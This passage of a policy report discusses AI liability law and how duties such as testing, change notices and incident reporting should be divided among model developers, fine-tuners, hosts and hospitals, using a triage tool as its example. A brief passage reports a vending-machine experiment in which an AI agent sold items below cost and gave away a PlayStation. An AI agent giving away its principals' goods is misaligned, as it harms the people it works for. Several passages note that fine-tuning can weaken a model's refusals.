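Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for any injuries the tiger causes. Strict product liability still requires proof of a defect. The ARCH Act would remove that requirement, but only for harms on the scale of at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

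If a tool missed one patient's heart attack, that patient would get nothing under the act. But the act would add up harm over any 12-month period, so a tool that missed enough heart attacks across hundreds of hospitals could cross the threshold. If the underlying model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train and met the act's other conditions, its developer would have to pay. The act exempts integrators and deployers from this liability, but they could still face ordinary negligence claims.

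The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would cover more ordinary injuries. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, so the developer would remain responsible for the triage tool's base model after the software firm retrained it.

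This is hard on a developer whose customer used bad data, though a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can at least test the results. The model bill makes the software firm jointly liable for harm it helped to cause. Courts would divide the damages partly according to what each firm knew and how much it contributed to the defect. They would also consider whether the developer had retested the model after fine-tuning, which would give it a financial reason to retest.

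Both model bills cancel contracts that make other firms indemnify a frontier developer, and the product liability bill also cancels contractual limits on claims brought under that bill. In the $5 million example, the software firm would still pay the hospital's share as well as its own, but the developer would have to pay its own $2.5 million. The bills go further than the European bar because they change what the firms owe each other as well as the patient's rights.

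### Whether it would make developers more careful

The argument for strict liability is partly about evidence. A patient who has to prove carelessness needs records of how the developer trained and tested its model, and the developer holds those records. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay even if the patient never finds the particular mistake.

The other argument, made by the legal research institute LawAI, is that firms tend to do too much of an activity when other people bear its risks, and that strict liability makes developers pay for the risks they create. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, or $100 million a year on average. Extra testing costs $30 million a year and would halve the risk. A developer that must pay for all the damage would do the testing, because testing would reduce the damages it pays by an average of $50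 million a year. Under a negligence rule, the developer might skip the testing if its competitors also skipped it and it expected a court to accept the industry's usual practice.

The calculation changes if the developer cannot pay the full damages. Lawfare calls this AI's "judgment-proof problem" and notes that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, which is probably more than any one AI firm could cover. If the developer in the example could pay at most $20 billion, testing would save it only $10 million a year on average, so it would have no financial reason to spend $30 million on testing. Strict liability works better for losses a company can survive than for the catastrophes the ARCH Act covers. For those, legislators would also need insurance requirements, direct safety rules or both.

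A different objection applies to open-weight models, because their developers can neither monitor nor recall them. The ARCH Act would make these developers strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later deployment or modified version. Some developers would probably stop publishing their largest models, leaving fewer options for hospitals that want to keep patients' messages on their own servers.

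The compute threshold would spare a student or a small firm. Expecting a company to think about misuse before an irreversible release would also be reasonable. But American courts may struggle to collect from foreign developers, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the leading open-weight models. The rule could discourage American releases while the foreign models remained available to the same users.

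Arnold argues that if the law penalises developers when their weights are stolen but lets them publish weights freely, they can escape liability by publishing. Arnold suggests limiting strict liability to the largest developers or letting other developers apply for a safe harbour, which would protect them if they met set conditions. The ARCH Act avoids this perverse incentive by covering published weights too, but it also discourages publication.

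Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay when a triage tool fails has a reason to control the training data, the system prompt and which hospitals use the tool. It may sell its own triage tool and stop supplying the health-software firm. That could make responsibility clearer, but hospitals would have fewer suppliers, and the developer might know less about triage than the firm it replaced.

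This risk is greater if the developer has to pay for mistakes it could not prevent. The developer could respond by charging medical customers more or requiring tests before release, either of which would keep the software firm in business. But if every indemnity were cancelled, the developer could no longer make a careless customer promise to cover the harm it caused. A narrower ban that cancelled indemnities only for the developer's own share of the fault would protect the software firm from the $5 million bill and still let the developer supply firms whose work it does not control.

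## Proposals for dividing the duties

Liability rules decide who pays after a tool injures a patient, but not who should have tested the tool or warned the hospital about a fault. Researchers and an industry group have proposed ways to divide these duties, and Colorado has tried to do so by statute. Most of the proposals give each firm the duties it is best placed to carry out, but they disagree about which firm is best placed, especially after fine-tuning.

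### Whether to regulate fine-tuners directly

Williams and colleagues compare three policies. A government can put duties on the firms that modify models, make the original developers limit the risks of modification, or add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and existing tort law.

The main reason to regulate fine-tuners is that they can undo the safety measures the law required of the developer. They can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap improvements, such as fine-tuning a model or teaching it to use a search engine. Most of these raised test scores more than training with five times the computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a firm can change a model a great deal and stay far below the EU's one-third threshold.

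The main reason not to give safety duties to fine-tuners is that there are so many of them. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Fine-tuners range from students to multinationals, and the same paperwork costs a small firm proportionally more, as certification did in defense contracting. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm. They suspect this is partly because harms are hard to trace back to a modification.

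A regulator that acts through developers has fewer and richer firms to supervise. In the triage example, a law could require the developer to limit which modifications its customers can make. But a developer held responsible for its customers' changes might ban medical fine-tuning altogether. If the developer's safeguards failed, the regulator would have no power over the software firm. The approach also works poorly for open-weight models, which the developer no longer controls.

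Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and would include some duties about modification in any law that regulates developers. They would regulate fine-tuners directly only if these firms could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which come mostly from the most capable models. It fits the triage tool less well, because a small, old model can miss a heart attack at least as easily as a new one. For medical products, how the model is used is a better reason to regulate the fine-tuner than how capable it is.

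### Matching duties to control and knowledge

Teichmann proposes four principles for allocating duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The table applies them to the question of who should test the triage model after the software firm fine-tunes it.

| Principle | What it asks | Whom it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who decides how the model changes? | The software firm, which chose the data, and the host, which holds the weights |
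| Foreseeability | Who could have expected the fault? | The software firm for medical errors; the developer for a general weakening of refusals |
| Benefit | Who profits from the product? | The software firm, the host and the developer |
| Capability | Who has the staff and money to test? | Usually the developer or the host |

The principles give different answers, so someone still has to rank them. Overall, Teichmann proposes that firms that train general-purpose models should have duties of transparency and safety, while firms that adapt or use those models should manage the risks of the particular use. Under this division, the software firm would be responsible for the test, even if the developer could do it better.

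Teichmann also uses control to explain why the EU AI Act relaxes some duties for developers of open models and leaves more to whoever puts the model to use. But the developer controls the decision to release the weights and can test beforehand how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

Teichmann suggests judging whether a fine-tuner should count as the provider of a new model by how much the model's behaviour has changed, or by whether it now has a high-risk use. Either test would probably cover the triage model, which the one-third threshold does not.

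*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software trade group BSA, proposes a similar division, with each company's duties based on which part of the chain it can see. Deployers see how the product is used and deal with the public, so BSA would have them arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. BSA compares this division to privacy law, which distinguishes between the company that decides why to process data and the one that processes it on instructions.

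BSA is right that a duty doesn't protect anyone if no one can perform it. GSA's attempt to bind open-model publishers that never see government data had this problem. But BSA's members would also benefit from a rule that limits each company's responsibility to what it already knows, and what a company knows depends partly on its duties. The only reason a developer doesn't know about missed heart attacks may be that no hospital has to report them. BSA would have the hospital receive complaints but does not ask it to pass them on.

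A company's role is also only a rough guide to what it has done to a model. BSA's "integrator" category includes both firms that just connect a model to an application and firms that fine-tune it first. Only the firms that fine-tune can weaken the model's refusals by changing its weights, so a duty to repeat the developer's safety tests should depend on whether a firm has changed the weights, rather than on its role.

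### Agents that combine several firms' products

These divisions assume that the firms involved are known in advance. That assumption can be false for an AI agent, which plans and carries out a task with little supervision. Reed and colleagues explain that the user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses how to pursue it and may use other AI systems and outside tools.

Suppose the hospital replaces its triage tool with an agent that also searches patients' records, sends photographs of rashes to another company's model, and books appointments through a third company's software. If the agent can pick new tools for itself, it may send a photograph to a supplier that nobody has contracted with, and a flow-down clause cannot bind that supplier. The practical answer is to let the agent use only approved tools, and to approve a supplier's tools only after the supplier has accepted the same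 duties as the others.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the wider difficulty a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility is spread over many firms. The EU AI Act relies heavily on each provider disclosing information to the next firm, which they argue does not deal with the problem adequately. They also argue that agents widen the existing knowledge gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

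They also doubt that an agent's risks stay the same after someone has assessed it. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version, supervised by a second AI agent, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The stakes were small, but a hospital should not assume that an agent will behave as it did at another hospital, where staff and patients may have treated it differently. The hospital needs its own trial, in which nurses see the agent's proposals but do not act on them.

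Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the agent primarily responsible. The other firms would share responsibility according to how much they contributed to the risk and what they knew, controlled and could have prevented. Patients and regulators would know which organisation to approach first, but the arrangement would be hard on a hospital whose supplier hid a fault, unless the hospital could recover its losses from that supplier.

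### Colorado's attempt to split the duties by law

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI act that gave separate duties to the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. It required deployers to take steps to prevent discrimination by these systems. Businesses objected to its broad risk-management duties and mandatory impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

The act never took effect. After two years of delays and failed amendments, it was due to start on June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the AI company x.AI challenged the act in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the act that summer while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

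The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, still divides duties between developers and deployers but requires much less of both. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's access to jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The duties are mainly to inform people and keep records.

| Organisation | Main duties under the 2026 law |
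|---|---|
| Developer | Tell deployers about intended uses, known harmful uses, kinds of training data and known limitations; explain how to monitor the system and review its output; give notice of material updates within a reasonable time |
| Deployer | Tell people it is using the technology; explain a bad outcome within 30 days; let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review |
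| Both | Keep records for at least three years |

The rule on updates covers changes to a model's parameters or default settings if the developer "knows or reasonably should know" that they are likely to affect the system's output in its intended use. This is useful because a firm that avoids testing has a weaker excuse than under GSA's clause, where the deadline starts only when the contractor identifies the change. But the law requires no tests, and developers have to disclose only the limitations they know about.

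The definition of human review is also stricter than most. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the system, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". Approving a rating every two seconds, as a nurse might, would not count as human review under this definition.

A firm that modifies a system becomes its developer if the change gives the system a use the law covers. The previous developer no longer counts as the developer if an unrelated firm changes the intended use. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals without changing its use does not transfer the duties. The law excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for the decisions it covers and their usage policy prohibits that use, so a developer can avoid the duties partly by writing a prohibition.

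For discrimination claims, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share. The law also voids contract terms that indemnify either of them for its own discriminatory acts, so Holland & Knight (2026) recommends reviewing AI vendors' contracts immediately. This ban wouldn't help the software firm with the heart attack claim, because that claim doesn't involve discrimination.

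Most of the law would not apply to the triage tool. It exempts organisations covered by HIPAA and their business associates, except in decisions about employment, and it also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. A Colorado hospital would only have to give its patients a general notice that it uses advanced technology. Exempting organisations that already have a regulator avoids duplication, but HIPAA regulates the data, not the quality of the model's answers. If the tool did not count as a medical device, neither HIPAA nor the Colorado law would require anyone to test it.

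Only the attorney general can enforce the developer and deployer duties. Until 2030, he must normally give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if correction is possible. For the fiscal year that includes the law's first six months, legislators gave his department $46,190, enough to pay for two-fifths of a full-time position. That is very little for a statewide law that covers hiring, lending, housing and insurance.

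The details were still in dispute in the autumn. Weiser's department published interim draft rules on October 6 and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that this promise would not bind the department, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1, 2027, as the starting date, though Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

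Colorado's experience offers little evidence about whether a statutory split of duties prevents harm, because nobody has yet had to comply with one. It does suggest that legislators can agree more easily on who should inform whom than on who should prevent the harm.

### How a rule on one firm can weaken the other's effort

A legislature might prefer to regulate only the firm that adapts the model, since that firm knows the use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use an economic model to show how this can make the product less safe. The players are a regulator, a developer and a specialist, such as the health-software firm. They move in this order:

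1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both.
2. The firms settle how they will share the revenue.
3. The developer chooses a level of safety, *b*₀, and pays for it.
4. The specialist raises safety to a final level, *b*₁, and pays for the increase.
5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue.

Either firm can withdraw if it would lose money, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, which leaves out every quality of the product except safety, their profits are:

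Developer: *s* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀ × *b*₀²

Specialist: (1 − *s*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Here *s* is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the firms' costs. Squaring the amounts means each improvement costs more than the one before.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, the point at which a little more would cost as much as it earned the firm. The final safety level is 0.50, and each firm's profit is its revenue share minus its safety cost, or 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

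The regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which is below its current level of 0.50. The developer can then spend nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to meet the minimum. The specialist spends 0.16 to do so and receives 0.20 in revenue, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.04. The developer also receives 0.20, which is more than it earned before, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

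Without the rule, the developer could not have gained this way. If the developer had spent nothing, the specialist would have stopped at 0.25, and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

| Minimum level of safety | Developer's part | Specialist's part | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
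| 1.0 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing as before. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer does only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and the specialist, again the "squeezed middle", is left with no profit.

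Minimums for both firms double the product's safety and leave each firm better off than with no rule. An informal promise would not achieve this, because once the developer had invested 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. Under the rule, each firm can count on the other to do its part. A contract could in principle do the same if each firm promised a minimum level of safety and could check the other's work. A flow-down clause for alignment duties would have to meet these conditions.

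Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs have this squared form and both firms receive part of the revenue, there is always some weak rule on the specialist that backfires. The danger is greater when the developer receives a larger share. But several of their assumptions matter greatly for the triage tool.

Buyers in the model pay more for a safer product, so the firms invest in safety even without a rule. A hospital that can't tell a safe tool from an unsafe one won't pay extra for safety. Firms selling to such buyers would invest little in safety without a rule, so even a weak one could help.

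Safety is also a single quantity, so the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer accepts that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the original model. If the company could not meet the minimum without the developer's work, the developer would have to keep doing that work or lose the sale. But if the regulator's test missed the inherited weaknesses, the developer could neglect them and the product would still pass.

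In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist can add safety but never reduce it. The fine-tuning experiments contradict this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote to a revised version and leave for later research. If fine-tuning destroys part of the developer's safety work, the developer has less to withdraw, so the backfiring effect would probably be smaller, and the case for testing the finished product would be stronger.

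Finally, the specialist's rule has to matter to the developer. A company that sells one model to thousands of businesses is unlikely to weaken that model because hospitals have a new regulation. But if the law makes only the device manufacturer responsible, the company is more likely to skip optional work for medical customers, such as sharing test questions or filing confidential information with the FDA. Laufer says the paper's model does not measure the effects of any existing law. It is most useful as a reason to consider, before regulating one firm, what other firms will stop doing as a result.

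### The duties in the triage chain

None of these proposals lists the contract terms a hospital would need. The table applies the proposals to the triage tool, assuming the software firm fine-tunes the model through the host's service.

| Duty | Party best placed | What binds it | Proof | Who is told when it fails | Do the proposals disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the original model's test questions, results and known faults | Developer | A flow-down clause through the software firm and host; EU law for some documentation | Dated results for the exact version and settings | Software firm | Little |
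| Test after fine-tuning | Software firm for medical tests; host for general safety tests | The hospital's contract with the firm, and matching terms with the host | Results before and after on the same questions, with an outside check | Hospital; also the developer if the original model has the fault | **Yes**, on who must test |
| Give notice of model changes down the chain | Developer, then host, then software firm | A flow-down clause with a deadline for each | Dated notice with a version number and list of changes | Hospital | **Partly**, on which developers owe notice |
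| Report incidents up the chain | Hospital, then software firm, then host | The same clause in each contract | Time-stamped report and acknowledgement | Developer, and the regulator for serious harm | **Partly**, on whether reports must go beyond the hospital |
| Keep logs and give access to them | Host for messages and ratings; hospital for nurses' decisions | Contracts; EU law once its high-risk rules apply | Retrieval of a case chosen at random | Hospital and anyone investigating the incident | **Yes**, on how much the developer should see |
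| Review each rating | Hospital | Its contract with the software firm and its own staff rules | A comparison of ratings, decisions and time spent | Hospital's head of patient safety | **Partly**, on whether the hospital answers first for the tool's faults |
| Withdraw a faulty version | Hospital to stop using it; host to restore the old one | Contracts that keep the old version available | A rehearsal before launch | Every organisation in the chain | Little |

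The proposals disagree most about who should be responsible for testing after fine-tuning. Teichmann and BSA would give the software firm most of the responsibility, because it changed the model and knows how it will be used. Williams and colleagues would start with duties on the developer and regulate the firm directly only if the remaining risk was unacceptable. Laufer and colleagues' results favour requirements for both. Splitting the test by subject, as in the table, seems best, because the software firm has clinicians who can judge an urgency rating, while the host has the weights and can run private safety questions for all its customers. The firm should still answer to the hospital, so that it and the host can't blame each other if a test is missed.

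Colorado's law requires notice only if the developer marketed or supplied the system for decisions of that kind, so the developer of a general-purpose model may not have to give any. The EU AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for firms that build on those models. The EU's approach suits the triage tool better, because a change to the model can affect medical answers even if the developer didn't intend it for medical use.

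Incident reports matter because a single hospital may not see enough cases to notice a fault. Suppose an update increases the share of heart attacks that the tool misses from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. A hospital where ten patients a month describe heart attacks to the tool would go from one miss every ten months to one every three or four, which could easily look like bad luck. If the software firm supplies 200 such hospitals and all of them report, it would see misses rise from about 20 a month to 60. It could restore the old version within weeks, and the developer could warn other firms that use the same model.

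Reports would reach the developer more reliably if filing one did not in itself bring blame. DoD's rule that a report alone is not evidence of inadequate security would be worth copying into the hospital's contract.

To find the cause, the software firm needs logs that link each patient's message to the rating, the nurse's decision, and the versions of the model and prompt in use. Under the EU AI Act, deployers will have to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A patient may have years to bring a claim, so the contract should set a longer period.

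Teichmann points out that logs can help developers improve their models but also raise privacy problems when they contain personal data. Giving the developer continuous access to every conversation would expose the conversations of patients who have no complaint. The hospital and host could instead keep the full logs and release the relevant records, without names, when someone reports an incident. The developer would learn less about ordinary use but would still receive records of cases in which its model may have failed.
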